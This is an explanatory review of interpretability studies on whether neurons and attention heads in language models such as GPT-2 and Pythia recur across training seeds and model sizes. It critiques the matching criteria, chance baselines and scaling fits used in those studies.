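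In the journal version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues give two arguments for expecting recurring neurons to be "monosemantic", meaning that they respond to a single thing. One is based on earlier work on toy networks, where the features that matter most for the loss each get their own neuron. The same features should matter most in every run that trains on the same data, so every run should end up with dedicated neurons for them.

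The other is combinatorial. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 features and each neuron responds to $k$ of them, chosen at random. If $k = 1$, a given neuron has the same feature as roughly ten of the 98,304 neurons in another run. If $k = 2$, there are about 50 million possible pairs, and the chance that any neuron in the other run has the same pair is about one in 500. At $k = 5$ the chance is effectively zero. This assumes that neurons pick up features independently. If some features tend to share a neuron, for example because they never occur in the same text, neurons that mix them could recur as well.

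### Families of recurring neurons

To find out what these neurons respond to, the team inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token as having some property or not, such as containing a digit. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v} \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v} \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

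Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the neuron's activation over the text, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens that have the property. If a neuron has activation 10 on the token "an" and 0 everywhere else, splitting the tokens by the label "is this token *an*?" leaves no variance within either group, so the score is 1. An irrelevant label does not reduce the variance, so the score is 0.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Example | Where, or how many |
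|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or word piece | Several neurons for "on" | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A neuron for one letter | 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | The token just before the current one | A comma in the previous token | Mostly layers 4–6 |
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, whatever the words | Various patterns over position | Layers 0–2 |
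| Syntax | A grammatical property | Plurals | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | A topic or kind of text | Medical abstracts, or places in Canada | A large number, many probably still unlabelled |

Some of these neurons look redundant because they recompute information the network already has in its vector for each token and, in GPT-2, its learned vector for each position. The team suggests that unigram neurons extend the token vectors. Near-duplicate unigram neurons sometimes differ in how they treat the same letters, such as "an", as a whole word, at the start of a word ("anagram") or in the middle of one ("gigantism").

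The same kinds of neuron also appear in OPT models. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, recording only whether each neuron was active. In the early layers, they found many neurons that detect single tokens or short sequences of tokens, and many others that never activated on a large and varied body of text. Gurnee and colleagues used the same procedure to find position neurons and got similar results. Neither team matched individual neurons between OPT and GPT-2, so the agreement is only about types of neuron.

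The 1,253 recurring neurons include duplicates, so the number of distinct functions is smaller, possibly a lot smaller. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. They paired each neuron with its best match in the other run, and several neurons can share the same match. A whole group of duplicates can therefore count as recurring even if the other run has only one such neuron.

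They considered several explanations for the duplicates. Weight decay may favor spreading a computation over several neurons, or some of the neurons may be left over from earlier in training. The duplicates may also share only a common feature while each responds to different rare ones, or they may form an ensemble whose independent errors average out. Very few pairs had nearly identical weights, which they take as support for the last two explanations. The rare-feature explanation also matters for matches between runs, because correlation depends mostly on the tokens where a neuron is most active, so two neurons can match well and still differ on rarer inputs.

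### What the neurons do to the output

A neuron's output weights determine its effect when it is active. In the simplest case, the neuron directly changes the scores of certain tokens. Multiplying its output weights by $\mathbf{W}_U$, the network's final matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores, gives approximately how much the neuron adds to each token's score.

Gurnee and colleagues found many prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a set of related tokens and leave most others unchanged. One raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a related set, such as every token containing an open parenthesis. Partition neurons split the vocabulary, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Nearly all the recurring neurons in later layers are one of these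 three types.

The skew, kurtosis and variance of a neuron's effects over the vocabulary indicate its type, so the team could look for the types in all five runs of GPT-2 medium. The share of neurons of each type at each depth was nearly the same in every run. Prediction neurons become more common from about the halfway point on, and suppression neurons abruptly take over at the very end of the network. Five Pythia models between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. This may be the paper's most convincing evidence of recurrence, but the recurrence is of a looser kind, because a neuron can contribute to the pattern without having an individual counterpart in another run.

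Surprisingly, suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. The team guesses that they become active when, for example, a year is plausible but uncertain. The network would then combine the outputs of several prediction and suppression neurons for years, each with its own errors, into a better calibrated estimate.

A neuron in the last layer of run a works quite differently. It has the 15th-largest weights in the whole network, and yet its direct effect on the token scores is the most uniform of any neuron, close to no effect at all. Gurnee and colleagues explain this by the LayerNorm step just before the final matrix, which divides the stream by a scale proportional to its length. The neuron writes a large vector in directions that $\mathbf{W}_U$ almost ignores. This makes the stream longer, so LayerNorm divides by more and all the scores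 shrink. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the stream without the neuron and $\mathbf{n}$ is the neuron's contribution, at right angles to $\mathbf{x}$, the scores shrink by the factor

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{n}\|^2}}$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the factor is 0.71. If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. The shrinkage reduces the gap to 1.41, and the probabilities become 80% and 20%. The order is the same, but the prediction is less confident (it has higher entropy).

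To test this, the team fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the effect with that of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Larger values sharply increased the LayerNorm scale but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. The team also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and lowers entropy. GPT-2 small has an even clearer pair. The account is incomplete, because raising the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy.

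Other neurons switch attention heads off. A head's attention weights sum to one, and heads often put nearly all of their attention on the marker at the start of the text. In the median head of run a, the vector copied from the marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends almost entirely to the marker adds almost nothing to the stream. One neuron in layer 4 writes a vector that makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the marker. When the team deleted the neuron's contribution to that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. The team gives five more examples.

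The reported entropy and attention experiments cover only run a, so they show what a few neurons do in one network of a given size. It is reasonable to guess that other seeds produce neurons with the same causal role, but the experiments don't test this.

### When recurring neurons appear in training

Nandan and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the five runs of GPT-2 small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of their 400,000 training steps. They also varied the excess correlation threshold. The table gives the percentage of neurons that pass each threshold, averaged across models.

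| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

They conclude that recurring neurons emerge early and then increase steadily. At their first measurement, a quarter of the way through training, the share of neurons that recurred at a threshold of 0.5 was already 83% of its value at three quarters, so most of the emergence happened before they started measuring. Stanford saved hundreds of checkpoints per run, and someone could use the earlier ones to find out when.

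More than 80% of the neurons that recurred at one checkpoint still recurred at the next, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the neurons above the threshold were drawn at random each time. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the layers just before the middle of the network. If 80% of the neurons from step 100,000 remained at step 200,000, then about a third of those above the threshold at step 200,000 were new. Some of these may have changed very little, since a neuron that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as newly universal.

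The share at 300,000 steps, 5.71%, is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in the fully trained GPT-2 small. The criteria differ slightly because Nandan and colleagues score each pair of runs separately, so a neuron can count as recurring in run b without recurring in c, d or e. They also used 5 million tokens, a twentieth as many as Gurnee and colleagues. In that much text, a neuron that is active on one token in a million is active only about five times, and two unrelated neurons can more easily appear to match by chance.

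### What happens without them

Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero and measured the change in loss and in the predicted distribution. Zeroing all the neurons above the threshold changed both substantially, and zeroing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This fits with the unigram neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found there, because every later layer receives the information they add. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing all the other neurons had a minimal effect. The pattern was the same at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6.

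Taken literally, the second result means that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94% of its neurons. That is hard to believe, especially since the unmatched neurons are active more often than the matched ones, so zeroing them should remove more. The paper doesn't give the number of unmatched neurons zeroed, but it describes them as a control, so the sample may have been about as large as the matched group. In that case, the result would mean that a recurring neuron matters more than a typical other neuron, which is a plausible and much weaker claim.

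Even then, it is unclear whether recurrence causes the difference. Recurring neurons have larger weights than others in the same layer, and removing any neuron with large weights will probably have a larger effect. A better control would be non-recurring neurons of similar weight norm and depth. Gurnee and colleagues warn that ablating one neuron can be misleading if near-duplicates do the same job, and removing neurons as a group does at least avoid that problem.

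### How firm is the 1 to 5% figure?

In Nandan and colleagues' data, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share of neurons that pass from 11.33% to 2.41%. This almost fivefold drop is larger than the difference between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium at a fixed threshold. The journal version of Gurnee and colleagues' paper adds a plot of how the number of universal neurons changes with the threshold, and its conclusion is more careful. The first version concluded that 1 to 5% of neurons "are universal" and took this as evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for most network behaviour. The journal version concludes that 1 to 5% pass a certain threshold and drops the remark about the unit, though its abstract keeps the original wording.

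The number of matched neurons depends as much on the baseline as on the threshold. A random mixture of neurons has an excess of about zero, so 1,253 neurons above 0.5 is far more than chance would produce. A neuron with an excess of 0.3 also matches much better than random mixtures do, but it falls below the threshold and counts as unmatched. In the two-neuron example, the excess was −0.19 or +0.26 depending only on how signs were treated.

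Subtracting the baseline also limits which neurons can count as recurring. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so if the best random mixture correlates with a neuron at 0.5 or more, the neuron's excess can't be above 0.5, even if every other run contains an exact copy of it. This would affect neurons whose activity largely follows a signal shared by most of the layer, because random mixtures would follow it too. A criterion based on raw correlation would count such neurons, but it might also count matches that have nothing to do with single neurons.

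### The other 95 to 99%

About one in 24 neurons in run a has a strong counterpart in the other runs in GPT-2 small, and about one in 79 does in GPT-2 medium. Someone who labeled the neurons in one model would therefore have to redo nearly all of that work for each new seed.

This does not imply that the other runs lack whatever the neuron represents. Suppose run a has a single neuron for French text, and run b represents the same feature evenly across $n$ neurons, each of which also carries $n - 1$ other independent signals of equal size. The best correlation is then

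$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If run b splits the French feature across two neurons, the correlation is 0.71, which passes the threshold of 0.5 excess correlation if the baseline is below 0.21. With four neurons the correlation is 0.5, so the excess can't be above 0.5 whatever the baseline. The neuron in run a then counts as unmatched, even though a linear combination of run b's four neurons would recover the feature exactly.

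A neuron that mixes features can also fail to match for a simpler reason. Say one neuron in run a responds equally to French and to legal text, and its closest counterpart in run b responds equally to French and to recipes. If the three features are independent and equally strong, the correlation is 0.5 and the pair again fails to match, even though another neuron in run b may respond to legal text. The combinatorial argument for why recurring neurons are monosemantic implies that this should happen very often. If most neurons respond to several unrelated features, hardly any will have an exact counterpart, even if all the runs learn the same features.

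A low share of recurring neurons could mean that the runs learned different features, or that they learned the same features but distributed them differently over neurons. Correlations between single neurons can't distinguish these cases. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment on the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which are more likely than single neurons to correspond to the features a network uses.

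## Does the recurring share of neurons rise or fall as models grow?

The 1 to 5% figure comes from networks with at most 98,304 neurons, while a network with 30 billion parameters has about two million. Gurnee and colleagues thought the number of recurring neurons might fall with size, partly because an earlier study had found that larger models had fewer neurons with a good plain-language explanation. Dravid and colleagues later compared much larger networks and found that the number of matches rises with size while the share falls. However, none of their pairs differ only in seed, and the few counts from pairs that do don't fit the trend well.

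### Matching from 100 million to 30 billion parameters

Dravid and colleagues paired existing models of roughly equal size from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), such as Pythia-160M with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, or OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B. For each pair, they ran about 10 million tokens of the Pile through both models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. The families split text into tokens differently, so the team cut the text only where both tokenizers put a boundary and averaged each neuron's activation within each piece. They call two neurons "Rosetta Neurons" if each is the other's nearest neighbour by correlation.

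The number of matches $R$ follows a power law in the average number of neurons $x$ in the two networks:

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{R}{x} = c\,x^{\alpha - 1}$$

The fitted exponents $\alpha$ lie between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because they are below 1, the number of matches grows with model size but the share of neurons that match shrinks. From the smallest networks to the largest, the number of neurons rises about fiftyfold, from 40 thousand to 2 million. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the number of matches rises by a factor of $50^{0.6} \approx 10.5$, so the share falls to 10.5/50, about a fifth of its starting value. At 0.5 it falls to about a seventh, and at 0.7 to just under a third.

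The fits have $R^2$ values around 0.99. This is weaker evidence for the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, which cover only three sizes, than for the OPT and Pythia pairs, which cover six. The team also tried a stricter count, keeping only neurons with matches in two other families, and the number again grew more slowly than the networks.

### Could chance produce the trend?

Larger networks offer more candidates, so one might worry that they simply produce more accidental matches. If the correlations between two networks of $N$ neurons were independent random numbers, the problem would be severe. Two neurons are mutual nearest neighbours when their correlation is the largest of the $2N - 1$ that involve either of them, so the expected number of pairs would be

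$$\frac{N^2}{2N - 1} \approx \frac{N}{2}$$

If correlations between neurons were independent, half of all neurons would match by chance, and the number of these matches would grow in proportion to model size. Real correlations aren't independent, so one has to measure the chance rate.

Dravid and colleagues used untrained networks and shuffled token positions to measure how many neurons match by chance. Both controls produced few matches, and the number didn't grow with network size. A likely reason for the low numbers is that a few neurons with extreme activations are the best accidental match for most of the others, and each can have only one mutual partner.

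These controls show that the trend depends on networks responding to the same text, but not that the matched neurons correspond closely. For example, two neurons that are both slightly more active on code than on prose have a weak but real correlation, and they count as a match if neither has a better partner. Shuffling removes that correlation along with the strong ones. A random rotation, the baseline that Gurnee and colleagues used, would be a harder test.

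The trend holds under a looser pairing rule. When the team required only that each neuron be among the other's $k$ best matches, the number of pairs rose but the exponents barely changed.

### Superposition

Superposition is the usual explanation for why most neurons don't match across seeds. A network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons, which causes some interference between features. Most neurons therefore respond to several unrelated features, like the neuron for French and legal text in the earlier example. Many arrangements of features over neurons work about equally well, and the seed affects which one a run ends up with.

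*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tests this in toy networks with 64 features, all known in advance. It compares two networks at each of three sizes (8, 16 and 32 neurons) that differ only in their initial weights. The two networks share more features as their size increases, but they arrange the shared features differently, and almost every neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other network is below 0.5. Two runs can therefore learn many of the same features and still have hardly any recurring neurons. Comparing sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons raised the alignment considerably at 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it at 8, perhaps because the two smallest networks shared few features to begin with.

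*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds evidence that the most important features are nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere little, while less important ones overlap more. This may explain why a few neurons recur, since an important feature may get a neuron mostly to itself in every training run.

### The capacity model

Dravid and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for the number of matches. They suppose that a network with $N$ neurons represents more than $N$ features, ranked by how much each one helps to reduce the loss. The feature of rank $r$ has importance

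$$w_r = C\,r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

They then define the isolation $s_r$ of a feature, measured in the neuron where it stands out most, as the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else, including a fixed amount of noise. If $s_r = 3$, the feature accounts for three quarters of that neuron's variance.

Higher isolation is useful, with diminishing returns. Reading a feature of variance 1 from this neuron is like measuring it with noise of variance $1/s_r$. If both are Gaussian, the uncertainty that remains has variance $1/(1 + s_r)$, and the information gained is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + s_r)$. Isolation is also limited. The total variance of $N$ neurons grows at most in proportion to $N$, and because of the noise, a given amount of variance can only buy so much isolation. The total is therefore at most $\kappa N$ for some constant $\kappa$. If training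 makes the best use of this budget, it solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

At the optimum, an extra unit of isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. Calling this common value $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{C r^{-\beta}}{1 + s_r} = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_r = \frac{C r^{-\beta}}{\lambda} - 1$$

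Isolation falls with rank until it reaches zero at some cutoff $r_0$, where $\lambda = C r_0^{-\beta}$. Substituting this for $\lambda$ gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad \text{for } r \ge r_0$$

Engineers call this a water-filling solution, a term from the problem of dividing transmission power among noisy channels. The best channels get power first, and worse ones get some only as the total power increases.

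The budget determines the cutoff. Treating rank as continuous,

$$\kappa N = \int_1^{r_0} s_r \, dr = \frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1$$

For large networks the $r_0^{\beta}$ term dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

The last step is to say which features produce a recurring neuron. Dravid and colleagues require $s_r \ge \tau$ for a threshold $\tau > 1$. Two features can't both account for more than half of the same neuron's variance, so each feature above the threshold has its own neuron. Solving for the rank at which $s_r = \tau$ gives the count

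$$R_\tau = r_0\,(1 + \tau)^{-1/\beta} \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

Because $\beta > 1$, the count grows more slowly than the network. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ of 2 to about 1.4.

When $\beta = 2$, the budget equation reduces to $\kappa N = (r_0 - 1)^2$. With $\kappa = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and 10,000 neurons, the cutoff is at rank 101 and 71 features have a recurring neuron. With a million neurons, the cutoff is at rank 1,001 and 708 features have one. So 100 times as many neurons give about 10 times as many matches. The absolute numbers mean little because $\kappa$ is arbitrary.

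### How much the fit proves

The team checked their reasoning by simulating pairs of networks with the predicted isolation scores and running the same matching procedure on them. The match counts grew at the predicted rate, with exponents within about 0.05 of theory. Mutual nearest neighbours therefore pick out isolated features when the features are arranged as the model assumes, but the simulation doesn't test whether real networks arrange them that way.

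*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about a theory that uses superposition to explain how loss falls with width. The theory predicts an exponent of 1, and the measured exponent in language models is 0.91, but the survey argues that such agreement doesn't identify the mechanism. Identifying it would require changing the width or the feature statistics and checking whether interference predicts the change in loss. The capacity model gets even less support from its exponent, because $\beta$ is a free parameter and some value of it fits any exponent below 1.

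The model also implies how the count should depend on the matching threshold, which is easier to test. If a feature has isolation $s$ in both networks and the interference in one is unrelated to that in the other, the two neurons correlate at

$$\rho = \frac{s}{1 + s}$$

The condition $s > 1$ therefore means a correlation above 0.5. In terms of $\rho$, the count is proportional to $(1 - \rho)^{1/\beta}$. With $1/\beta = 0.6$, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 should remove about a fifth of the matches, but in the seed data from Nandan and colleagues it removes nearly four fifths. Their threshold applies to excess correlation, so the raw correlations are higher. A baseline of 0.2 would raise the predicted loss only to about a third, and matching the data would take a baseline of about 0.38. The model probably predicts too many recurring neurons far above the threshold.

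### Selective shared neurons and a mixed remainder

The capacity model also predicts that as the network grows, features well inside the cutoff become cleaner while the remaining neurons become more mixed, which Dravid and colleagues call the Neuron Polarization Effect. The average isolation of the recurring features grows as $N^{(\beta - 1)/\beta}$. The total isolation of all other features grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$ and is spread over nearly all of the $N$ neurons, so the average per neuron shrinks towards zero. With $\beta = 2$, making the network a hundred times larger makes the recurring neurons about ten times as clean and the rest about ten times as mixed.

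To test this in language models, the team measured whether each neuron's output weights favour a small set of tokens, using the kurtosis of its effects over the vocabulary. Average kurtosis rose with model size among Pythia neurons with a match in OPT and stayed near zero among the rest. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. For image models, the team gave the vision-language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. As model size increased, the share of yes answers rose among matched neurons and fell among the others.

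Some of the rise in selectivity among matched neurons could come from a selection effect. If selective neurons are more likely to match, and a smaller share matches in larger networks, the average selectivity of the matched group can rise even if the neurons as a whole don't change. This effect wouldn't explain why the unmatched neurons in image models became less selective, so that drop is the better evidence for polarization.

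Matched neurons also become more specialised as models grow. In larger Pythia models, the passages that activate them most come increasingly from code and mathematics, relative to how common these are in the Pile. A random sample of unmatched neurons shows no such shift. Every Pythia model trained on the same text, so the shift isn't due to larger models having seen more code.

One case study used a single matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, where JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens. The neuron found almost all of them, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, chosen by the same rule for its response to JavaScript, scored 0.09. The gap is large, but it comes from only one pair of neurons.

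### Does the trend hold between seeds?

The pairs that Dravid and colleagues studied differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture as well as seed. If a new seed is the smallest possible change, two seeds of the same model should share more neurons than two models from different families. But the exponent for seeds would match the one for families only if the differences between families removed the same proportion of matches at every model size.

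Model families may become more alike as they grow. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared Pythia seeds at several sizes and found that attention heads that attend to the previous token develop on more similar schedules across two different architectures when both networks are larger. If the same is true of neurons, this growing similarity explains part of the growth in matches between families. The count of matches between seeds would then grow more slowly, and the share would fall faster than Dravid and colleagues found.

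Training methods matter too. The image model DINOv2 shows a clear scaling law, but its successor DINOv3 does not. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps its internal representations close to those from earlier in training, and the team suspects that this changes how features are arranged over neurons.

The seed-only counts from Gurnee and colleagues give three points, and they are hard to reconcile with any single curve:

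| Network | Neurons | Share recurring | Number recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 465 |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |

The power law's constant $c$ can differ between families, which could explain the gap between the two networks of equal size, but then only the two GPT-2 models can be compared. The larger one has 2.67 times as many neurons, so with an exponent of 0.6 the number of recurring neurons should rise 1.8-fold, from 1,530 to about 2,760. It actually falls to 1,253, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.2. Starting from Pythia-160M rather than the smaller GPT-2 model would give an exponent of 1.0, meaning a constant share.

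GPT-2 small may be an outlier. Gurnee and colleagues found nearly identical distributions of correlations in the other two networks, and more pairs of neurons with similar weights in GPT-2 small. These near-duplicates raise the count under their best-match rule. Matching only mutual nearest neighbours would count each partner once, and might shrink GPT-2 small's lead. However, the counts from Dravid and colleagues can include weak pairs that Gurnee and colleagues would reject. The studies may disagree partly because of their criteria rather than the networks.

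A falling share of recurring neurons doesn't mean that larger runs have less in common overall. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models reconverge faster late in training. This is compatible with the capacity model, in which the features with recurring neurons are the most important ones. With $\beta = 2$ and the values used above, these features carry 98.6% of the total importance at 10,000 neurons and 99.9% at a million, while their share of the neurons falls tenfold.

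The PolyPythia runs would allow a direct test. Their 410-million-parameter models have as many neurons as GPT-2 medium. If the exponent between seeds is 0.6, about 840 of those neurons, or 0.85%, should recur under Gurnee and colleagues' criterion, compared with 1.26% at 160 million parameters.

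## How stable are attention heads across seeds?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons. Researchers usually describe circuits in language models largely in terms of heads, so whether a circuit found in one training run also exists in another depends partly on whether its heads do.

Bali and colleagues measured how well attention heads match across seeds, using far more training runs than the neuron studies did. Heads in the first and last layers matched closely, and heads in the middle layers matched less well. However, two heads with little in common can still get a high matching score, and the paper doesn't report the score expected by chance, so the results are harder to interpret.

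### The training runs

The team trained 26 configurations. Of these, 24 cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), MLP layers (present or absent) and optimizer (Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay). Each of these 24 has 50 runs that differ only in seed. The other two are GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, trained with Adam and with AdamW, with 5 runs each.

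That makes 1,210 runs, but the models are small, with about 7 million to 124 million parameters. GPT-2 small trained on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, and the others on 2 billion tokens of C4, another collection of web text.

### The score in four steps

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the team searches for each head's best counterpart. They choose one run as the anchor and score each of its heads against the other runs of the same configuration:

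1. For one prompt, they compute the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of head $h$ in the anchor and head $h'$ in the same layer of another run.
2. They average this over 100 prompts to get $s(h, h')$.
3. They repeat this for every head in that layer of the other run and keep the highest value.
4. They average these best values over all the other runs.

With $N$ runs, and $\mathcal{H}_n$ for the heads in the same layer of run $n$, the stability of head $h$ in anchor $m$ is

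$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_{h' \in \mathcal{H}_n} s(h, h')$$

A score of 1 means every other run has a head with exactly the same attention pattern on these prompts. The prompts are unfinished passages of 15 to 80 tokens, written by ChatGPT in formats ranging from diary entries to the first lines of a program.

The third step allows several heads in the anchor to share one partner, as in the best-match rule for neurons. The fourth step can hide large differences between runs. For example, a head with a stability of 0.70 might score 0.70 against every run, or have a perfect match in 60% of runs and score 0.25 in the rest. This difference matters to someone studying a circuit. Gurnee and colleagues checked this for neurons and found small gaps between runs. Bali and colleagues plot the run-by-run scores for one 8-layer configuration but don't summarize the spread.

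### The dip in the middle layers

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLPs, trained with Adam, the average score falls from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rises in the last layers. In some layers the heads are all stable or all unstable, while other layers have a mixture. The average score also dips in the other deep configurations. The least stable layer is between 40% and 80% of the way through the network in the 8- and 12-layer models, and the difference between the most and least stable layers is larger in deeper models.

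That difference is also slightly larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16. The matching rule could cause this, because the best of 16 candidates tends to score higher than the best of 8.

The team reports average scores and doesn't set a threshold for a match, so no figure for heads corresponds to the 1 to 5% for neurons.

A head could score badly because its counterpart developed in a different layer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports that previous-token heads appear at about the same point in training across Pythia seeds, but in varying places. To allow for this, Bali and colleagues repeated the matching with every head in every layer as a candidate. Scores rose slightly and the trend over depth stayed the same, so the same-layer rule does not explain the dip. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, though more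 of the matches in the middle layers came from neighbouring layers.

Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single run, averaging each head's similarity to the others in its layer. Heads differ most from one another in the middle layers. Plotted by layer, this similarity has the same shape as stability across runs.

This makes the dip ambiguous. If all eight heads in layer 1 attend in nearly the same way, any of them will match any layer 1 head in another run, so a score of 1.0 doesn't show that individual heads recur. In a layer with eight very different heads, a head scores high only if the other run has a specific counterpart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two unrelated heads score 0.95 in layer 1 and 0.35 in layer 5. If the observed scores exceed these baselines by 0.05 in layer 1 and 0.35 in layer 5, the middle layer would give better evidence that individual heads recur.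 The team plots both curves but doesn't subtract one from the other.

### What would chance produce?

Bali and colleagues give no null baseline for any of their scores. The random rotation used for neurons doesn't work for attention heads, because a random mixture of attention patterns can contain negative weights, which a real attention pattern can't have. We can still calculate what unrelated heads would score in simple cases, and the result varies enormously.

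Take two heads that each attend to a single token, chosen at random from those available at each position. The flattened patterns then have a cosine similarity equal to the share of positions where the two choices agree. At position $t$ there are $t$ tokens to choose from, including the current one, so for a prompt of $T$ tokens the expected similarity is

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{t}$$

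Two heads that each attend to one randomly chosen available token at every position have an expected similarity of 0.46 on a 5-token prompt and 0.09 on a 50-token prompt. Matching a head to the best of several candidates raises both figures. Two heads that spread their attention evenly over all the available tokens have a similarity of exactly 1 on any prompt, although neither favors any token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) reports that heads in early layers tend to attend very evenly. This may partly explain why layer 1 scores so high.

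Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, most of all in the middle layers. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer text. But some of the drop occurs because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token has one option and the second has two, and these positions make up a large part of the pattern in a five-token prompt. Even random heads would therefore score much lower on longer prompts.

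The score of 0.70 applies only to prompts of 15 to 80 tokens. These models can read up to 1,024 tokens at once, and the score would probably be lower on texts of that length.

### The first token

Even on longer prompts, two heads can score high because both attend mostly to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink if it receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. In the earlier example, two heads that put 0.8 of their attention on the first token and the rest on different tokens scored 0.94. If they put 0.9 there, the score rises to $0.81/0.82 \approx 0.99$, even though one head could put the rest on the previous token and the other on the subject of the sentence. The table gives the score for other shares, assuming that the two heads have no other token in common.

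| Attention on the first token | Cosine, rest on one token | Cosine, rest spread evenly over five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Two heads that put 0.6 of their attention on the first token and have no other attended tokens in common would score 0.69. That is about the average for layer 5 of the 8-layer model, so a score of 0.70 isn't enough to show that matched heads have more in common than attention to the first token.

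Attention heads often put a large share of their attention on the first position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran 40-token passages through OpenAI's 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the passage put 0.563 of their attention on the first position. Erasing the first token's identity left this almost unchanged (0.561), but replacing its position vector with that of the next position cut it to 0.017. The heads were therefore responding to the position, so two heads both attending to it is weak evidence that they respond to the same things in the text.

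Sinks also occur in small models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this test, 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, have a sink, and sinks are present even in Pythia-14M. In the models that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) covers, 35 to 63% of heads are first-token sinks.

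Attention sinks probably don't cause the dip in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last, so they should raise scores in the middle of the network relative to the ends. If the same is true of the models Bali and colleagues trained, removing the first token would make the dip deeper. They didn't measure sinks, so this is a guess.

Removing the first token also changes which heads count as similar. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis, 2026) compared heads in ten pretrained models from five families, first with the sink included and then with it dropped and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one. Dropping the sink reversed between 17 and 47% of judgments about which of two heads is more similar to a third. Finding a head's best match depends on these judgments. Papamichalis recommends the Aitchison distance,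 which compares the ratios between attention weights. Its square is the exact sum of one term for how much attention the sink takes and another for how the head divides the rest.

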